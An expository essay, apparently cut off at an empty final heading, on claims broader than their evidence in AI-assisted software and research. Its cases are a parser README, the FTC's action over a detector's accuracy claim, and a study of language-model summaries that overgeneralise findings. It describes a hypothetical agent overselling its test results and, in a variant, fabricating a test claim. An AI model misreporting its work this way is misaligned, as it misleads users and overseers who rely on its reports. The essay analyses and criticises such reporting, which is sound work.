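# Overselling in AI-assisted software and research: claims broader than their evidence

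## The parts of a claim and the ways it can go wrong

Overselling means claiming more breadth, certainty or importance than the evidence supports. It occurs in research papers, press releases and the pages that introduce software projects, and a text can oversell even when every number in it is correct. Language models now write a good deal of this material. These are programs that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and they can then write prose or code on request. Developers usually also adjust the model towards answers that human or automated judges prefer, which is called preference training.

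People oversold their work long before they had AI assistance. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010) examined 72 clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In 58.3% of the abstracts, the conclusions contained "spin", wording that plays up the treatment's benefit despite that result. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them. Depending on the kind of claim, 33% to 40% of the releases went further than the paper did.

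### A parser and forty test files

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a file parser. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A parser reads a file and converts its contents into a form other programs can use. The file format has several versions. The agent writes the parser, runs it on 40 files, all in version 2, and gets the right output every time. It then describes the parser in the README, the page that introduces a software project, as "a general, production-ready solution".

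The sentence claims more than the forty files support, even though forty out of forty is a good result and nobody has made anything up. The gap is easier to see when the sentence is split into its four parts: a result, a scope, a degree of certainty and a judgement of importance.

The result is what happened when the tests ran, which here was correct output for all 40 files. The README sentence leaves this out, so a visitor has no evidence to check its adjectives against. What the result shows also depends on what "correct" means. If it means that the output matched a reference copy, the tests checked the parsing. But if the program only had to finish without crashing, the parser could have swapped two columns in every file and still passed.

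Scope is the set of cases, users, inputs or conditions to which a claim applies. "General" covers every version of the format, and presumably files of any size from any program that writes them, but the tests covered one version. Overgeneralisation is stating a finding for a wider range of conditions than was studied, and it doesn't require a word as strong as "general". "The parser reads these files" is a generic, a present-tense statement that doesn't specify how many cases it covers. A visitor with a version 3 file could reasonably think the statement applied to that file.

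Certainty is how firmly the writer asserts the claim. Writers lower it with hedges ("may", "suggests") and raise it with boosters ("clearly", "proves"); the README has no hedges. Sumner and colleagues graded causal statements on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks well below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) took a claim from one machine-learning paper and varied its strength while leaving the evidence unchanged. A model trained for the purpose then scored each variant from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). A variant that opened with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, while one that opened with "we formally prove" scored 0.85 because the evidence consisted of plots and correlations. This demonstration used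 a single paper, and the variants differ in content as well as firmness, but it gives a fair idea of how much wording alone can overstate a claim.

That leaves the judgement of importance, which the README makes with "production-ready" and "solution". Software is in production when real users depend on it. Whether a parser is fit for that depends on its speed with large files, how it handles damaged or malicious files, and whether anyone will fix it when it breaks. Forty clean passes on ordinary files are not evidence of any of these. READMEs do invite some salesmanship, though. GitHub's *About the repository README file*, a help page from the site that hosts many software projects, lists what a README typically includes. "Why the project is useful" is second on the list, which doesn't mention what the author tested.

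The parts of a claim can change independently, even in opposite directions. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, paired 800 findings from scientific papers with the versions that appeared in news stories and tweets, and asked people with degrees in the relevant fields to judge causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately. In one pair, the paper described a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and dieting among adolescents. The retelling changed fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and said that such talk "could" lead to eating disorders. The claim had become broader and causal, but less certain. Across the whole set, certainty rose in about 33% of both news and tweet pairs, while generality rose in 42.5% of news pairs and 67.4% of tweet pairs. The judges agreed only modestly,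 so these figures are rough, but they are still a reason not to treat "exaggeration" as a single quantity.

### What forty passes establish

The tests do support something, and it is possible to say how much. Let *p* be the share of files on which the parser fails, among all the files in the source from which the forty came. If someone picked the forty at random, each file passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all forty pass with probability (1 − *p*)^40. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of forty would be a one-in-twenty event:

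(1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

So the tests rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 7.2% for files from that source. That is still consistent with about 720 failures a day at a company that reads 10,000 such files a day. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect of interest, and warns against inferring from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. The same warning applies here, since a parser that fails on one file in fifty would pass all forty tests nearly 45% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need 299 tests without a failure, and to lower it to 0.1%, 2,995.

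All of this depends on the words "at random". Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, separate two reasons for testing software. Operational testing estimates reliability, using inputs with the same statistical distribution as those the program will meet in use. Debug testing looks for bugs, often using the inputs most likely to expose them. Debug testing may well be the better way to find bugs, but it gives no technically defensible estimate of the program's reliability afterwards. Frankl and colleagues noted that only a small minority of industrial organisations used operational testing. A folder of forty files that a developer or an agent put together to exercise the code is probably not a random sample of anything, and in that case it does not support the 7.2% figure either.

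If the agent kept repairing the parser until all forty files passed, those files can't serve as a fresh sample of what the parser will encounter, because they shaped the program. A subtler problem arises if all forty came from one export from one application. They may be near copies of each other, which would make them much weaker evidence than forty distinct files.

Even in the best case, the bound covers only version 2. The sample contained no version 3 files, so the calculation would come out the same whether the parser could read every version 3 file or none. A sample of four thousand version 2 files would shrink the bound for version 2 to less than a tenth of a percent, but it would still provide no evidence about version 3.

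Testing some version 3 files would help, and so would an argument from the format's specification. If the specification shows that version 3 differs from version 2 only in a field that the parser skips, a reader has a decent reason to expect the parser to handle version 3 files. A claim's support is whatever in the evidence gives a reader reason to accept the claim, including a reasoned step like this one from tested cases to untested ones. Statisticians have long allowed for such background knowledge. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the results of random tests with information about the inputs and prior assumptions about how likely the software is to fail. The README in the example includes neither the extra tests nor the argument.

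### Four faults

Change the facts a little and the same README goes wrong in quite different ways.

If 38 of 40 files passed and the README gives the number as 40, the README contains an error, a statement that does not match the facts it reports. The difference matters more than it may seem, because two failures in 40 raise the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 7.2% to about 14.9%. But the error is easy to find, because anyone who reruns the tests will see two fail.

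If an agent ran no tests but wrote "tested on 40 files" because READMEs often contain a line like that, the claim is fabricated. For research, the US Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, and it excludes honest error from misconduct. The National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct as of December 2025, quoted by Northern Kentucky University, includes misconduct that a person commits through "artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools", so handing the work to a machine is no defence under the foundation's rules.

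In the original case, the agent oversold its result: it ran the tests and reported them accurately, but the README's claim was too broad. Rerunning the tests doesn't reveal the problem, because all forty files pass again. The claim may even be true, if the parser does read every version of the format, but the README still gave readers no reason to believe it.

Finally, the README might call the parser "groundbreaking". This is editorialising, which means adding judgements of novelty, quality or importance to a report of what was done. Test files can't show whether a parser is groundbreaking, because that depends on what other parsers can do. Editorialising also occurs in medical research. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* covers 71 trials in a blood cancer. In 20 of them, the investigators described unfavourable results in optimistic language,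 often calling nonsignificant findings "encouraging". Some judgements are justified. If the format is obsolete and no other program reads it, the author may say so and call the parser useful.

These faults are not always easy to tell apart. Writing "We formally prove" above a set of plots reports a proof that doesn't exist, so it could count as an error or worse, rather than just strong wording. Omission can also change which fault a claim has. If the agent had tried ten version 3 files, seen all ten fail and left them out of the README, then "general" would contradict evidence the agent already had. In research, the Office of Research Integrity's definition of falsification includes omitting results such that the record no longer represents the work accurately.

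The faults also differ in how likely a reviewer is to catch them. If the developer offers the parser to an existing project, it arrives as a pull request, a proposed code change with a description for the project's maintainers to review. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page that shows the maintainers this description, the changed lines and the results of automated checks. The checks would expose the two failing files if they included the tests for those files, and the list of changed files would show that the test folder was missing. The word "general" would go unnoticed beside the passing tests, even though those tests all concern version 2. Research papers go through peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a manuscript and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. Peer reviewers usually work from the text and do not repeat the experiments, so a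 wrong count is hard for them to spot, but they can see when a claim goes beyond the reported tests.

### The sentence the tests support

If the forty files were a random sample, the README could read "Correctly parsed 40 of 40 version 2 files, chosen at random from the project archive. Other versions not tested." A careful author might add that the failure rate for version 2 files in that archive is below about 7%, at 95% confidence. If the files were just the ones available, the author has to narrow the claim to "correctly parsed the 40 version 2 files in the test folder" and leave out the percentage.

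The claim shouldn't be much weaker than that. "May be able to read some files" is safe, but it leaves out most of what the forty passes established. Someone with a thousand version 2 files to read would learn less from it than from the test results.

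## Why a claim can be unsupported without being false

The README's claim that the parser is "general" may turn out to be true, even though the parser's forty tests covered only version 2. Whether the developer was still wrong to make the claim depends on the difference between a claim being true and being supported by evidence.

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, while whether it is supported depends on the evidence and reasoning its author offers. An author could have the same evidence whether version 3 files parse correctly or crash the program. Calling the program "general" based on that evidence would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though the author did the same thing in both.

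Readers have to decide whether to rely on a claim before they know whether it is true, and a lucky author gives them no better grounds for that decision than an unlucky one. So if the unlucky author was at fault for writing "general", the lucky author was too. Showing later that the claim was true doesn't change what evidence the author had at the time. A judgment based on results comes too late to help those readers, though people often judge that way and could insist that a claim that harmed nobody was no fault.

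Ordinary conversation has rules for both truth and support. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people expect each other's contributions to serve the purpose of the exchange, and he divided this expectation into maxims. One tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false, and another is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." An enthusiastic developer who sincerely claims that a parser is general, without adequate evidence, follows the first maxim but breaks the second. Grice compared conversation to helping in a kitchen, where a cook who needs sugar doesn't expect to be handed salt. By extension, a helper who passes white powder from an unlabelled jar without tasting it has been careless, even if it turns out to be sugar.

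Listeners generally assume that speakers follow the maxims, so they also take an unqualified statement to have evidence behind it. Grice noted that someone who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. He also described how the maxim about evidence can clash with the maxim of being as informative as the exchange requires. For example, a visitor with a version 3 file wants a yes or a no, and the developer has no evidence for either.

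### A detector tested on research abstracts

In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, acted against Workado over an accuracy figure based on the wrong kind of text. Workado sold a tool that labels text as human-written or AI-generated. Its website advertised 98% accuracy, in places 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other models.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway trained the model behind the company's tool for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado did not build or train it. The students used research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they reported an accuracy of 98.2% and labelled the result "in-domain", meaning it applied to the kind of text the model had learned from. Workado advertised almost the same number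 for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and for text from models the students hadn't used in training.

The students had also tested the model on non-academic text. Its best accuracy there, on a mix of human and AI writing, was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. Workado ran no tests on non-academic text.

It is easy to confuse these last two percentages. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) is more careful, and ties the figure to AI-generated text that was not academic. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the share *h* of human texts that the model classified correctly follows from

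0.5 × 0.532 + 0.5 × *h* = 0.745, which gives *h* ≈ 0.96.

A coin toss would clear only half of the human writers. On that assumption, the comparison is fair for catching AI text but not for the tool as a whole, and the press release applied a figure to more than the test had measured. The FTC didn't need to do this, since 74.5% is already far below 98%.

Most of the examples in the table of the two faults come from the case. The wording is condensed, and the bottom-left example is invented.

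| | Breadth supported | Breadth not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported facts right** | "98.2% accurate on research abstracts by people and by ChatGPT" | "98% accurate on your content", on the strength of the tests on abstracts |
| **Reported facts wrong** | "92.8% accurate on research abstracts" (the writer has swapped two digits) | "Trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, and 98% accurate on your content" (the training data were abstracts) |

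The table doesn't show whether the broad claim is true. The students' results are strong evidence against Workado's claim, which puts the company in a worse position than the parser developer. But even if nobody had ever tried the model on non-academic text, the advertisement would have lacked support when it ran, and a later score of 98% on marketing copy wouldn't change that.

Anyone who compares the bottom-left sentence with the students' results will find the swapped digits. A reader who checks the 98% at the top right the same way will find nothing wrong, even after rerunning the tests, as with the parser. To find the problem, the reader has to ask what kinds of text customers will submit and check whether the test set includes them. Correcting the digits is quick and needs no new evidence, but to fix the broad claim, the seller has to test marketing copy, give a reason to think it resembles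 abstracts in the ways that matter, or narrow the claim.

A wrong figure for abstracts misleads people who want to check abstracts, while an over-broad claim harms everyone else. In its complaint, the FTC gave the examples of a student falsely accused of cheating and a journalist whose article an editor rejects. Some of the harm can occur even if the broad claim is true, because people who think a question is settled have less reason to run the missing test.

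### What makes evidence adequate

Grice did not say how much evidence is adequate, or what connects a piece of evidence to a claim. Toulmin addressed the connection in *The Uses of Argument* by dividing an argument into a claim, the data behind it, and a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. A challenger can ask for the data ("What have you got to go on?") and then for the warrant ("How do you get there?").

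In one of Toulmin's examples, the claim that Petersen is not a Roman Catholic rests on the data that Petersen is a Swede and the warrant that a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Because the warrant allows for exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier, such as "presumably" or "probably". Petersen may still be a Catholic, in which case the speaker had good support for a false claim, the opposite of a lucky guess, which is true but unsupported.

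Workado had data from the students' result on abstracts, but it also needed a warrant such as "a detector that sorts abstracts this well sorts marketing copy equally well". The company had no evidence for that rule, and the students' other results contradicted it. Adding a qualifier such as "presumably" wouldn't have helped much, because the problem was the inference from abstracts to marketing copy.

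Under the severity requirement, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) states it, there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found a flaw if there were one. If little or nothing has been done that could have exposed the flaw, a pass doesn't count as evidence.

The requirement can be put in numbers. Suppose someone draws 200 pieces of marketing copy at random and the detector classifies 196 correctly, which is 98%. The severity with which the claim "accuracy is above *a*" passes this test is the probability of a worse score if the accuracy were only *a*:

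severity = 1 − P(196 or more correct out of 200, if accuracy is *a*).

For *a* = 90%, the severity is above 0.9999, because a detector with 90% accuracy would almost never get 196 or more right. For *a* = 97%, it is only about 0.72, because a detector with 97% accuracy would get that many right 28% of the time. So the 196 correct answers are strong evidence for "over 90%" but rather weak evidence for "over 97%". The tests on abstracts are no evidence for either claim, because the model would have scored 98.2% on them whether its accuracy on marketing copy was 98% or 50%.

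Toulmin and Mayo can disagree about whether background knowledge is enough to support a claim. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are highly probable. An expert on detectors might think that one trained on abstracts will probably also work on student essays. On Mayo's account, that expectation isn't enough unless someone has done something to rule out the ways it could be wrong. Toulmin's scheme allows the expectation as a warrant, provided that the author can defend it and qualifies the claim to match. His scheme seems to suit broad claims better, since nobody can test every kind of case. But the author must state the warrant, or readers can't judge it.

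### Evidence before the advertisement

US advertising law treats support and truth as separate requirements. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before they publish them. Its reasoning resembles Grice's. An objective claim implies that the company has grounds for it, and consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. An advertiser without grounds therefore deceives people about the evidence, even if the product works as claimed.

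How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on what the advertisement says. If it says "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least those tests. Otherwise, the FTC weighs several factors, including the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

Evidence that arrives after publication does not absolve the advertiser, but if it proves the claim true, the FTC will often decide that a complaint is inappropriate. If a case goes ahead, the agency may write a narrower order because of that evidence. According to a note to the statement, the date of the evidence matters only when the charge is lack of substantiation, so evidence from any date can be used when the charge is falsity.

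The FTC's complaint alleged that Workado's 98% claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated". The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by a vote of 3–0. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. The company did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, so the FTC's account remains an allegation. The letter that Workado had to send its customers is entirely about the lack of evidence, stating that the FTC "says we didn't have proof to back up those claims".

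### Three objections

Being false and being unsupported are separate faults, though a broad claim can have both. If the parser's README says "reads all versions" and a version 3 file crashes it, the claim is false. But the claim was unsupported before anyone tried that file, and it would have been unsupported even if the file had parsed. Many broad claims also can't be disproved by a single counterexample. A detector with 98% accuracy gets one text in fifty wrong, so one mistake doesn't disprove the advertised accuracy.

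Generics are harder still to refute. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generics in science communication* that "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can mean some people, many people or all of them. A person who gets no benefit refutes only the last reading. They asked 432 people to rate research conclusions in various wordings, and collected another 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople judged the generics to be more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. So an author can defend a generic on its narrow reading after many readers have taken it broadly. It may be unclear whether the generic is false, but readers can check which of its readings the study supports.

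Going beyond the tested cases is not a fault in itself, but it needs a good reason. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, observes that virtually all scientific claims go beyond the existing evidence, and Toulmin noted that rational prediction is impossible for anyone who rejects every warrant from the past to the future. A chemist who tests ten samples of a pure compound can reasonably generalise to the next one, because samples of a pure compound should behave alike. Workado had no comparable reason to expect marketing copy to behave like abstracts.

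Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that a scientific conclusion can be entirely proper even if it is false, it goes against the total evidence, and its author doesn't believe it. Their argument covers conclusions that scientists address to other scientists, in papers, talks and posters.

Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued between 1907 and 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. The theory was false, and Bragg knew it could not explain some results by another physicist, Charles Barkla. In a private letter of 1910, Bragg called his theory the best model available and added, "I have no right to claim more." Yet the work drew other physicists to the problem. Bragg used high-energy X-rays and saw them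 behave like particles, while Barkla used lower-energy ones and saw them behave like waves. Because both men had published their conflicting conclusions, physicists found out that the way they produced the rays mattered.

Dang and Bright argue against requiring scientists' claims to be true, justified or believed. When research groups divide up a hard problem, they will reach conflicting conclusions, some of which must be false, so requiring truth would block work that the field needs. Requiring justification fails too, they argue, because a scientist's total evidence includes how often findings in the field have failed to hold up, and that record can outweigh any single study. Requiring belief would favour scientists who don't know the record or think themselves exempt from it.

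We can accept much of this without excusing overselling, because Dang and Bright replace the rules they reject with another. An author's conclusion must be one the author would have good reason to believe if their only evidence were the latest study, done by the field's proper methods, and the literature the field expects its members to know. This rule still requires support, and Workado's claim fails it because the tests behind the claim contained no marketing copy. Dang and Bright evidently think Bragg's conclusion passes, though whether it does depends on how much of Barkla's work counts as required reading.

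They also restrict their argument to claims aimed at other scientists, and say that statements to policymakers must meet a different standard. READMEs and advertisements are written for users, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Even with research papers, the audiences are getting harder to separate. Peters and colleagues note that people increasingly use chatbots to learn about scientific findings, so a conclusion written for specialists can quickly reach readers who don't know the specialists' conventions.

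Dang and Bright give good reason not to call a paper oversold just because its conclusion proves false or its author has private doubts. But their replacement rule has a weakness, because it lets each subfield set its own standards. Peters and colleagues cite several analyses in which scientists used generics for findings from small, unrepresentative samples. If a subfield accepts that habit, the rule may permit it.

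### Conjectures and hype

Dang and Bright acknowledge that scientists could avoid the problem by hedging, for example by offering an idea as a candidate for further investigation. They don't pursue this because they are more interested in how scientists take up each other's claims than in the wording. The wording matters for overselling because it changes what the author needs to support. Claiming that X-rays are particles requires evidence that they are, while claiming that the particle theory deserves more tests requires only a reason to think the tests would be worthwhile, which Bragg had.

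Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes something similar for research done with AI. When a claim exceeds its evidence, the author can collect more evidence, weaken the claim, narrow its scope or change its status, for example from a finding to a conjecture. Li also proposes that authors state the stronger claim their evidence does not support next to the one it does. For the detector, that would mean writing "not tested on marketing copy" beside the 98.2%. The paper is conceptual, so it provides no evidence on whether readers would take notice.

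Calling a claim a conjecture doesn't always fix the problem. Readers have to see the label along with the claim, so the word "conjecture" in a paper's closing paragraphs isn't enough if the title states a result. The label also has to apply to the part that lacks support. One version of Workado's advertisement described a tool with "a 98% accuracy rate" that discerns whether a text is "likely" human or AI-generated. There, "likely" qualifies the verdict on each text but not the 98% figure. Nor does the label excuse an author who withholds contrary evidence. "We conjecture 98% accuracy on marketing copy" would mislead readers if the writer had seen the 74.5% figure and left it out.

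One of Intemann's cases shows that a caution can do little when the rest of the coverage suggests the opposite. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported on a trial of stem cell therapy in 18 stroke patients, under a headline about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk. The trial was designed to test safety and had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that the cells had caused anyone's recovery. Six of the patients had serious adverse effects. The article mentioned the trial's size and purpose, and the lead researcher warned against "overselling" the results but also described a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again.

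Intemann calls this hype, defined as exaggerating the benefits of research or technology, or the evidence for them, in a way that obscures risks or invites unwarranted inferences. Hype differs from misconduct because the underlying study can be sound and every sentence about it can be true. It can also work by omission, as when news stories describe athletes' enthusiasm for an injection but don't mention that trials have found little benefit. Overselling is slightly broader than hype because it includes exaggerated dangers, which Intemann treats separately as "alarmism".

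Intemann argues that identifying hype requires value judgements. One is about what the communication is for. A grant proposal can emphasise potential benefits because experts will check it, but the public has less protection. Another is about how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong. Applying the FTC's factors also involves weighing consequences. Intemann therefore criticises studies that detect hype by counting how often articles mention benefits and risks. In one set of news articles about gene editing, 61.4% discussed risks or uncertainties, but many focused on designer babies, a speculative worry that may have distracted readers from more immediate ones.

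This makes overselling harder to measure, but whether evidence supports a claim is still not a matter of taste. Whatever someone thinks about the stakes, the students' tests on abstracts included no marketing copy. Values do affect whether an author should speak before the evidence is strong. Intemann gives the example of Patricia Hunt, a biologist who found in 1998 that bisphenol A, a chemical leaching from plastic cages, had damaged the eggs of laboratory mice. The same chemical was in baby bottles, and Hunt warned the public while there was still little evidence about people. Industry representatives called this alarmist. Intemann thinks that accepting weaker evidence can be reasonable when children's health is at risk. A scientist in Hunt's position can give the warning without overselling by saying that the harm has appeared in mice and that possible harm to infants is reason enough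 to act.

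## How summaries make findings broader

A summary can easily leave out details that limit a finding, such as who took part in a study or how long it lasted. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models' summaries state results more broadly than the original scientific texts. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals.

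### Three shifts in wording

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three shifts, and their paper gives randomly selected examples of each.

A summary can turn a claim about a specific or quantified group into a generic one. One abstract reported that, among patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, those who took aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. In a summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, this became "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The summary omitted the diagnosis and the 90-day period, and turned a result about some patients into a general statement about the two drugs. The sentence opened with "the study suggests", but that hedge doesn't narrow the claim.

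A summary can also broaden a finding by changing the past tense to the present. Another abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" these extra heartbeats. The present tense makes a result about the people in the trial seem to apply to coffee drinkers in general.

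Finally, a summary can turn a description into a recommendation. In one abstract, researchers wrote that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet in "secondary prevention" (preventing further illness in people who already have a disease). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for patients with cardiovascular disease. Researchers sometimes avoid giving advice because they think the evidence is too weak, though these researchers had come close to giving it.

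Generics were the most common of the three. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised 200 abstracts, 51 summaries introduced a generic, 41 moved from past to present tense, and only 5 introduced a recommendation. Models also made the opposite changes. When given a plain request for a summary, the four older models added recommendations in 19 cases and removed them in 30. The older models were therefore biased towards generics and the present tense, but recommendations were, if anything, less common in their summaries than in the abstracts.

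### Ten models and three prompts

Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts from eight leading journals, half from medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They added 100 full articles on clinical studies, each with an expert summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if its results included at least one generic, present-tense claim or recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed. The measure is coarse because a single generic claim or recommendation makes a whole text count as generalised.

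The models received one of three prompts. The first only asked for a summary. The second added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had made models more accurate in earlier research. The third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries by experts, and the models' odds were 4.85 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that nearly five times as many of the models' summaries contained a generalised conclusion. If a quarter of the expert summaries had contained one, the models' share would be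 roughly 62%.

The models differed a great deal in how many of their summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions (see table). Twenty of the abstracts themselves had generalised conclusions too.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
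| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest counts as a group, and none differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was still double that of the abstracts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's. Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly broader than the abstracts (*p* = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as not significantly broader (*p* = 0.064), but neither result meets the 0.025 threshold they set for this analysis.

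Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. The best evidence comes from the two LLaMA models, which they ran at the same setting and whose counts rose from 51 to 89. The Claude counts also rose, from 19 to 40, although they ran Claude 2 through a programming interface and the later versions on a website.

### DeepSeek and the request for accuracy

DeepSeek's row in the table hides changes in both directions. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion and 80 did not. With the plain request, DeepSeek broadened 29 of the 80 and narrowed 3 of the 20:

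20 + 29 − 3 = 46.

With the instruction to avoid inaccuracies, it broadened 67 of the 80 and narrowed none:

20 + 67 − 0 = 87.

DeepSeek broadened 36% of the restricted abstracts when prompted for a summary and 84% when prompted for an accurate summary.

Across the models, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to people thinking of something more when they try not to. A simpler explanation is that the prompt doesn't mention scope. A model that turns "reduced" into "reduces" hasn't changed a number or invented a result, so an instruction against inaccuracies may not prevent it. That would explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it made things worse. The study tried only one wording, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved the other way, from 31 to 24.

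### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each next word from a list of candidates with different probabilities. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of candidate *i* at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

Suppose a model gives "reduced" a 60% chance of being the next word and "reduces" a 40% chance. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of "reduced" rises to about 64%. At 0, the model picks the most likely word, so it would always write "reduced".

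Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries of abstracts with the temperature set to 0. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, which would reduce a 50% rate to about 19%. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the lower setting for important work, although many chatbot websites don't let users change it.

A temperature of 0 can help only where the narrower wording was already more likely. If the model had given "reduces" a 60% probability, it would have produced the broader claim every time at that setting. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials at temperature 0, with instructions to use only what was in the record. An annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for none. The worst average, 1.55, was for claims that went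 beyond the trial data. This is one person's judgement of a small sample, and the category covers any unsupported addition, so the score doesn't show how often the models broadened a finding.

### Is the source the right standard?

Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original text. They did not assess whether a study's evidence supported its authors' conclusions or the model's broader ones. They reasoned that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original, whatever its merits.

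A summary can therefore pass the test and still oversell if the abstract already did. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had generalised conclusions, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals but only 20 of the 100 medical ones. With the plain request, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the general science abstracts had them. Nearly all of the model's net increase came from medicine, where leading journals prefer the past tense, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts. Their results may be weak evidence about fields where researchers already write in generics.

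Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that a summary can also fail the test when its broader claim is reasonable. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, so treating them as the limit makes any looser wording count as an error. Readers often want a summary to explain what a result means, and researchers generalise much more freely in the discussion sections of their own papers. On this view, the study measured how closely summaries followed a text, which can't distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

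Grawitch is right about some individual cases. The sentence about the Mediterranean diet goes barely further than its source, and whether the one about coffee goes too far depends on how well the trial's participants represent other people, which the coders didn't consider. But the objection doesn't explain the overall result very well. Experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* summarised the same articles, and their summaries weren't significantly broader than the originals, so a useful summary can keep the limits in. They were writing for doctors, though, and Peters and Chin-Yee concede that a press office might have done worse. Readers' desire for interpretation also wouldn't explain why a request for accuracy produced broader claims.

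Even when the broader claim is reasonable, it omits details that readers need to judge for themselves how far the result extends. Someone who reads only the aspirin summary doesn't know that the researchers counted clots for 90 days, or that all the patients had osteoarthritis.

### What abstracts leave out

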